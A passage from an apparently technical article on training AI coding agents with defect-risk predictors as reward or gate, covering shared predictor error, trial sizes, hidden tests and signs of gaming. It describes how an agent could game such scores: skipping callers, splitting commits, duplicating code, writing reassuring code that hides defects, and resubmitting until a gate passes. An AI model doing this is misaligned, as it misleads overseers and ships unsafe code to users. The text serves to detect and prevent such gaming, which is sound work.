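Removing size features may reduce accuracy only slightly, as the Prime Video results suggest. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* also avoids developer metadata and file history, so a version of its predictor without size features would share few features with Meta's regression. However, a predictor that takes the whole diff as input can still infer the diff's length, so the designer should check whether its scores correlate with size.

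Tests differ most from the other predictors because they run the code. A system could also write new tests for each change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) evaluated two methods of doing this, using automated assessors to judge whether the tests had caught real bugs. The assessors reported real bugs significantly more often in bad diffs than in good ones for one method, but not for the other.

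A reviewing model is the most promising way to detect skipped callers, if it is given the task description and the surrounding code but not the agent's own account of its work. It may be less reliable for estimating overall risk. The Prime Video team found that simply prompting a language model had limited success, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score was 21 percent higher than Sonnet 3.7's when the prompt included examples.

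Mixed ensembles make the choice of rule more important. The worst-score rule protects against a member that underrates a risk, but it also lets a single member's overestimate raise the combined score. If one member penalizes long changes, a complete edit to six callers can get a high combined risk even when the tests and the reviewing model find nothing wrong. The agent would then still gain by skipping callers, unless another member scored the incomplete edit as even riskier. A disagreement penalty has the same problem, since the members disagree about the complete edit. It is therefore safer to average the risk predictors' scores and give a reward only if the hidden tests pass.

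### Measuring shared error before training

A designer can estimate how much error the members share by optimizing against one of them and checking how much the others' scores also improve. For example, the agent could make 64 attempts at each task, and the designer would pick the one with the best score from member A. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with their largest models for scoring summaries. The chosen summary scored 2.21 points higher than a random one on the model used to choose it. On average, the gain was 89 percent as large on other models from the same pretraining run and 76 percent as large on models from other runs.

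Following is not a fault in itself, because members should agree when an attempt really is better. An outside measure of quality is needed to tell the difference. Suppose every member predicts an average risk of 10 percent for the passing attempts, and hidden tests and human review find defects in 10 percent of them. For the attempts that A prefers, the results are:

| | Average attempt | Attempts that A prefers |
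|---|---|---|
| Risk according to A | 10% | 4% |
| Risk according to B | 10% | 5% |
| Risk according to C | 10% | 9% |
| Defects found by tests and review | 10% | 9% |

B's score falls by five points, but only one point is a real improvement, so B shares most of A's error. C's score falls only by the real improvement, so C is the better predictor to combine with A. With 300 tasks, the standard error of the 9 percent figure is about 1.7 points. The sample is large enough to cast doubt on B's 5 percent but not to show that defects fell at all.

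Random noise in the outside measure can distort this test because, as Afrin and Shihab show, it looks exactly like an error that all members share. They suggest using two measures with independent errors, such as hidden tests and human review. The designer calculates each member's error against both measures, then takes the covariance between the two sets of results, which cancels the noise. This doesn't work if tests and reviewers overlook the same slow defects. Guaranteeing a limit on the shared error also takes a lot of data. In their maths experiment, 80 pairs of answers gave a limit too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000.

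The same sampled attempts can help predict the effect of stronger optimization. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that if training with a KL penalty of strength η on member A reached its optimum, member B's average reward would be

Σ wₖ r_B(yₖ) / Σ wₖ, with wₖ = e^(r_A(yₖ)/η)

where yₖ are attempts by the untrained agent and r_A and r_B are the two members' rewards. A smaller η gives more weight to the attempts that A likes best. The designer can replace r_B with the hidden-test result to see whether A's favourite attempts are also better ones. In their experiments, such estimates usually needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, which is cheap for short answers but expensive for a coding agent. The estimate becomes less reliable as η shrinks, and it can't reveal an exploit that appears in none of the sampled attempts.

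The designer can find some of those exploits in a short trial run by training a copy of the agent on A alone and regularly scoring its attempts with the other members. If their scores improve along with A's while the hidden-test results get worse, adding those members to the reward would not have stopped the exploit.

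## Testing whether real defects fell

A falling risk score shows that training changed what the agent writes, but not that the agent's code changes cause fewer defects. No published experiment has tested this with agents, and the closest evidence comes from a trial in which people got risk warnings about their diffs.

### Meta's trial of risk warnings

Paraspatki and colleagues ran a five-week randomized trial on diffs in the riskiest 5 percent by Meta's Diff Risk Score, excluding configuration changes. The 7,981 control diffs went through ordinary review, while the other 7,813 each got an additional recommended reviewer. Authors who tried to land one of these 7,813 diffs without approval from that reviewer or another top-recommended reviewer saw a pop-up prompting them for a reason.

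| Outcome | Treated diffs relative to control |
|---|---|
| Abandoned by the author | +13.09% |
| Final version below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Versions per diff | +4.89% |
| Comments | +6.18% |
| Reviewers' active time on the diff | +0.97% |
| Time from publication to landing | +0.45% |

These are relative changes. If 30 percent of control diffs ended below the threshold, for example, 32.9 percent of treated diffs did.

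The score may have fallen because authors and reviewers found and removed real risks. The extra comments and versions support this. But authors may instead have trimmed, split or reworded their diffs until the score dropped, which would also produce more versions and more abandoned diffs. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the final score is a model output, not an observed outcome, and that a lower score may not mean fewer incidents. They did not report incidents for the two groups.

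Four further measurements could separate the two readings:

| Measurement | If the code is safer | If the diff only looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per original piece of work, including resubmitted diffs | Fewer in the treated group | About the same in both groups |
| Faults that experts find in the first and final versions, without knowing which is which | Fewer in the final version | About the same in both |
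| Risk score of the final code with the original title and test plan | Stays low | Rises again, if wording lowered it |
| What authors did after abandoning a diff | Redesigned or dropped the change | Landed the same code in pieces |

The treatment combined a warning with an extra reviewer, so a fall in incidents would not show that the score itself helped. A third group with the reviewer but no warning would show how much the warning added.

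### How many changes a trial needs

Incidents are so rare that a trial needs a very large number of changes. For two groups of equal size, a common rule gives the number of changes per group as

n ≈ 16p/δ²

where p is the control group's incident rate and δ is the difference the trial should detect. With this many changes, a real difference of size δ has an 80 percent chance of reaching significance at the usual 5 percent level. The 16 comes from the variance of the difference between two rare rates, about 2p/n. For 80 percent power, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, and 2 × 2.8² ≈ 16.

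If 0.2 percent of changes cause incidents, a 20 percent fall is a difference of 0.0004, and detecting it takes 16 × 0.002 / 0.0004² = 200,000 changes in each group.

| Control rate | To detect a 50% fall | 20% fall | 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 32,000 per group | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.9% | 7,100 | 44,000 | 178,000 |
| 5% | 1,280 | 8,000 | 32,000 |

The 5 percent row matches Prime Video, where about 5 percent of commits have historically caused incidents, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*.

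The number of incidents matters more than the number of changes. If the fall is a fraction r of the control rate, the rule becomes np = 16/r², so detecting a 20 percent fall takes about 400 incidents in the control group at any of these rates.

Meta's trial was far too small to test reliably whether real defects fell. In the test data of Abreu and colleagues, about 0.9 percent of the riskiest 5 percent of diffs caused a SEV. If the same rate applied in the trial, the control group had about 72 SEVs, and the smallest fall the trial could reliably detect was √(16/72) = 47 percent. This rule of thumb slightly overestimates the figure because it uses the control rate for both groups, and a more exact calculation gives 42 percent. If the warnings prevented a fifth of SEVs, the trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting the fall.

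The real effect could easily be smaller. In the example above, 2.9 more diffs in every 100 ended below the threshold. Even if those diffs no longer carried any risk, incidents would fall by only about 3 percent, and detecting that would take roughly 2 million high-risk diffs per group. The extra review might have made other diffs safer too, but we can't tell from the score by how much.

A company as large as Meta could run a big enough trial, but it would take months. The organization that Abreu and colleagues studied had 305 SEVs in three months. If half of all its diffs were in the control group, reaching 400 control incidents would take about eight months. A trial of a single agent would take longer. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's agent RACER landed about 3,000 diffs a week, so it would need more than two and a half years to land 400,000.

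Automatically approved diffs are even harder to study because they so rarely cause incidents. Diffs that went through RADAR, Meta's automated review system, caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other diffs. If 0.2 percent of other diffs cause incidents, detecting a 20 percent fall in the rate among RADAR diffs would require 10 million diffs per group.

To test the reward itself, a designer would randomly assign tasks to two agents, one trained on tests alone and one trained on tests and the risk score. A third agent, trained with a simple penalty on the size of its changes, would show whether the predictor adds anything beyond that penalty. The designer should count incidents per task, since splitting a change into several commits lowers the rate per commit. The designer should also report how many tasks each agent completed, since an agent that lands no changes causes no incidents.

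### Faster checks

Because incidents are so slow to accumulate, most of the evidence during development has to come from other checks.

Hidden tests are the most useful of these, especially tests based on defects that took months to find. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foresight-SWE, a benchmark of 212 tasks built from pairs of pull requests. The second request in each pair fixed a defect introduced by the first, a median of 88 days later. An agent gets only the original task, and its solution is then run against the tests from both requests.

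On average, 11 models completed the original task 60.7 percent of the time, but only 14.8 percent of attempts also passed the tests from the later fix. So about three quarters of the solutions that would normally count as successful failed those tests. When five of the models were given a description of the defect, they fixed it in 91.2 percent of cases.

These tests can expose an agent that lowers its risk score by leaving things out. In one task, reordering some steps made the code read a generator twice, although a Python generator yields its values only once. The developers' fix changed one line, and all 11 models missed the problem. A predictor that relies on size would score the faulty and correct versions about the same, but the test from the later fix distinguishes them.

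The benchmark contains only defects that somebody found and fixed, and an agent could avoid one of them while introducing another. It also doesn't penalize unnecessary guards. One attempt at each of 212 tasks is enough to reliably detect a rise from 15 to about 26 percent, but not a much smaller one. Any gain should be compared with the effect of a simple prompt. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to consider unstated edge cases raised its share from 18.4 to 31.6 percent and lowered its completion of the original tasks by less than two points. The same prompt made Claude Sonnet 5 worse on both measures.

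Expert review can find faults that no test covers, but the reviewers should not know which agent wrote a change. They should see both agents' solutions to the same task in random order, without titles and with the same formatting. If the trained agent's solution is better 60 percent of the time, about 200 pairs are enough to show it.

Reviewers may find fewer defects simply because the trained agent has learned to write reassuring code. Seeded defects, which the designer inserts on purpose, can reveal this. Suppose reviewers examine 200 changes from each agent:

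| | Trained on tests alone | Trained on tests and risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects found | 30 | 20 |
| Share of seeded defects found | 60% | 40% |
| Estimated real defects | 30 / 0.6 = 50 | 20 / 0.4 = 50 |

When the seeded defects are used, the estimates for the two agents are equal, and the only difference is that the second agent's mistakes are harder to see. Without the seeded defects, the second agent would seem to have made a third fewer mistakes. The estimates assume that seeded defects are as hard to find as real ones. Seeded defects are often easier to find, so realistic ones based on past bugs are better.

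A held-out predictor, one that plays no part in the reward, is the easiest check to run and can score every checkpoint. It is also the weakest check, because it probably shares errors with the predictor in the reward. A held-out score that does not improve along with the reward is a useful warning, but an improvement is only weak evidence that real defects fell. The held-out predictor also stops being independent if the designer repeatedly uses its score to choose checkpoints.

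### Signs of gaming to plot during training

The most useful plot shows the risk score and the hidden-test failure rate on the same fixed tasks. If the risk score keeps falling while hidden-test failures do not, the agent is probably exploiting the predictor. Plotting the agent's habits alongside them helps to identify how. Here is a made-up run:

| Training step | Average risk score | Hidden-test failures | Commits per task | Files per task | Duplication score |
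|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 8% | 25% | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 5% | 25% | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.33 |
| 600 | 3% | 29% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.41 |

The duplication score measures how closely new functions resemble functions already in the project. Up to step 200, the agent seems to be improving. It touches slightly fewer files, which may be useful restraint because agents tend to edit too much at first. From step 200 to step 400, the risk score falls by more than a third while hidden-test failures stay the same. The agent also splits its work and copies code instead of updating shared functions. The designer should return to the step 200 checkpoint.

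The increase in failures from 25 to 29 percent is weaker evidence because, with 500 tasks, each figure has a standard error of about two points. The habits are easier to measure, since every attempt provides a count.

No single habit proves that an agent is gaming the score, since some tasks need several commits and some good solutions touch few files. It helps to plot files touched as a share of the files the task requires. It also helps to set limits for each measure before training, because researchers may otherwise be tempted to explain away a bad trend when the reward looks good.

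### Waiting for real labels

Real defect labels arrive slowly after an agent's changes are in use, and a change first labeled clean can later turn out to have a defect. *IRJIT* (2022), a paper on a simple defect predictor, cites work showing that ignoring these delays can give false estimates of a predictor's performance.

In a trial, every change needs the same follow-up time. If the trained agent's changes landed more recently than the other agent's, they will seem safer because their defects have had less time to appear. A short follow-up also makes a trial less sensitive. If people discover only half of the incidents in that time, the trial needs about twice as many changes to detect the same effect.

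Equal follow-up is still not enough if one agent's defects are harder to notice. Suppose 10 percent of each agent's changes are defective and every undiscovered defect has a constant chance of surfacing each day. Half of agent A's defects surface within 90 days, but half of agent B's take more than 180:

| Follow-up | Known defects, agent A | Known defects, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 5.0% | 2.9% |
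| 180 days | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| 365 days | 9.4% | 7.5% |

After 90 days, B seems 41 percent safer, although both agents are equally bad. This could happen if B learned to write guards that silently skip bad data. Silent defects are common even in ordinary code. In 129 of the 212 Foresight-SWE tasks, the original code failed the later test by giving a wrong result instead of raising an error. The designer should plot each agent's known defects over time to see whether the gap closes, and audit a random sample of apparently clean changes from each agent.

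Automated tests can provide some labels earlier. Tian, Song and Su (2026), in *Just-In-Time Quality Assurance with Assistance of Automated Defect Prediction and Code Testing*, combine test results with a waiting time, because treating every pass as a clean label would mislabel defective changes that pass the tests. On 43,011 changes from five projects, the full system's F1 scores were 5.1 to 13.2 percent higher than those of three simpler combinations of testing and prediction.

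Comparing agents with people cannot replace a trial. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a slightly lower share of bug-inducing commits in agents' pull requests than in people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32 percent less often than human commits. But 55.4 percent of Claude Code's commits mentioned bug fixing, 1.32 times the human rate, so the agent was doing a different mix of work from people.

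### Recalibrating and retraining the predictor

A predictor trained on human commits may give an agent's commits scores that are generally too high or too low. With enough labels from the agent's own merged changes, the designer can correct this by fitting

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The constant a adjusts the overall level. The slope b measures how well the score still separates risky changes from safe ones, and a slope near zero means it no longer does. At an incident rate of 0.2 percent, collecting even 50 incidents takes 25,000 changes.

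This correction matters for a gate, but it has almost no effect on training. If the reward is the log-odds, GRPO's standardization cancels both a and b as long as b is positive. The attempts keep the same order, so the agent can still exploit whatever it was exploiting before. To change the order, the designer has to retrain the predictor on the agent's changes.

Gates also distort the data for recalibration and retraining, because blocked changes never land and so get no label. One remedy is to release a random 5 percent of the blocked changes after careful human review and count each one 20 times in the data. But the review may prevent some incidents. If high-risk diffs cause incidents 1 percent of the time under ordinary review and 0.5 percent with an extra reviewer, a predictor retrained on diffs that got the extra review will predict 0.5 percent. The gate may then stop triggering the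 extra review, and the rate would return to 1 percent. Meta's control group avoids this problem because its high-risk diffs got only ordinary review.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They call a predictor stable if it is accurate for the outcomes that follow when people act on it. Repeated retraining can produce a stable predictor, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the standard guarantees apply only when predictions influence behaviour weakly. When the influence is strong, a single stable predictor may not exist. A reward is meant to influence behaviour strongly, so a designer can't assume that retraining will produce a stable predictor. Even if it does, *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024)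 notes that a stable predictor can be far from the best one.

A coding agent could go through a cycle like this:

1. The predictor associates long test plans with safety, so the agent writes long plans for every change.
2. The designer retrains the predictor on the agent's latest changes. All of them have long plans, so plan length no longer predicts anything, and the predictor ignores it.
3. The agent lowers its score by leaving callers unchanged instead.
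4. The designer adds examples of missing callers and drops the older data. If the predictor learns again from human commits that long plans are safe, the original exploit returns.

Keeping the old data should help prevent the last step. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this on chat answers with a gold reward model. They retrained a reward model on the policy's latest answers and then trained the policy again, for four rounds in total. Combining the data from every round and restarting the policy from its original version each time worked best. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed, but most methods gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

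Restarting the policy mattered because an agent may fail to unlearn an exploit. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training from the previous policy, it overoptimized in the second round and did not recover.

Predictors need retraining even when no agent is exploiting them. *KG-Commit* cites a 2018 study by McIntosh and Kamei that found that the properties of bug-inducing changes shift over time. After each retraining, the designer should test the new predictor on later changes and on examples of every exploit found so far.

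### Using the score for review or as a gate

A team can also use the risk score without training the agent on it. The score can decide which changes need extra review or testing, or which changes to hold back. The same prediction error then does less damage:

| Use of the score | Effect when a risky change gets a low score | Pressure on the agent to lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Directing review or tests | The change gets only ordinary checks | None directly, if the agent never sees the score |
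| Holding back changes | The change lands | Grows with the number of resubmissions |
| Reward | Training makes similar changes more common | Applies to every attempt |

The evidence for gates is encouraging but doesn't come from randomized trials. Mockus and colleagues report that Meta's gate stopped 16 percent of diffs during the winter 2023 code freeze, and that authors landed about a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42 percent more diffs landed and SEVs fell by 52 percent, or 66 percent per landed diff, but other things may have changed between the two winters. It is also unclear from RADAR's results how far a gate can be relaxed. Adams and colleagues raised RADAR's limit from the safest 25 percent of diffs to the safest 50 percent and saw no sign of harm, but their incident figures combine diffs from before and after the change.

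A gate can create almost as much pressure to game the score as a reward does if the agent sees the score and can try again. Suppose a risky change has a 10 percent chance of scoring below the threshold each time the agent rewrites it. After ten independent rewrites, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A team can reduce this chance by hiding the score, limiting resubmissions and sending repeated failures to a person. But hiding the score could also withhold information that would help the agent fix a real problem. The team could instead tell the agent which part of the code needs attention without giving it a number to lower.

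If a team later trains the agent on changes that landed, it also brings back pressure toward low scores, even though the score never appears in a reward. When half of the agent's changes pass the gate, learning to imitate only those moves the policy by ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats. With a fixed threshold, this pressure ends once every change passes, but it continues in every round if the team keeps resetting the threshold to pass only the lowest-scoring half of the agent's changes. The team can avoid most of it by using hidden tests to choose training examples and including good changes that the gate blocked.

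A risk score can give people the wrong incentive too. In Meta's diff-level model, predicted risk rose with the number of reviewers and test coverage, probably because engineers already give dangerous code more attention. Mockus and colleagues write that they could not deploy a model that seemed to encourage developers to review or test less. They could use other features with little loss of accuracy. A developer can recognize that testing less to lower the score is absurd, but a training algorithm would reinforce attempts with fewer tests.

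Training on the score can also make it useless as a gate, because an agent that has learned to score below the threshold will get risky changes through as well as safe ones. A team that wants to use risk scores for both training and gating therefore needs a separate predictor for the gate, with different labels and inputs, and should keep that predictor's scores out of training.
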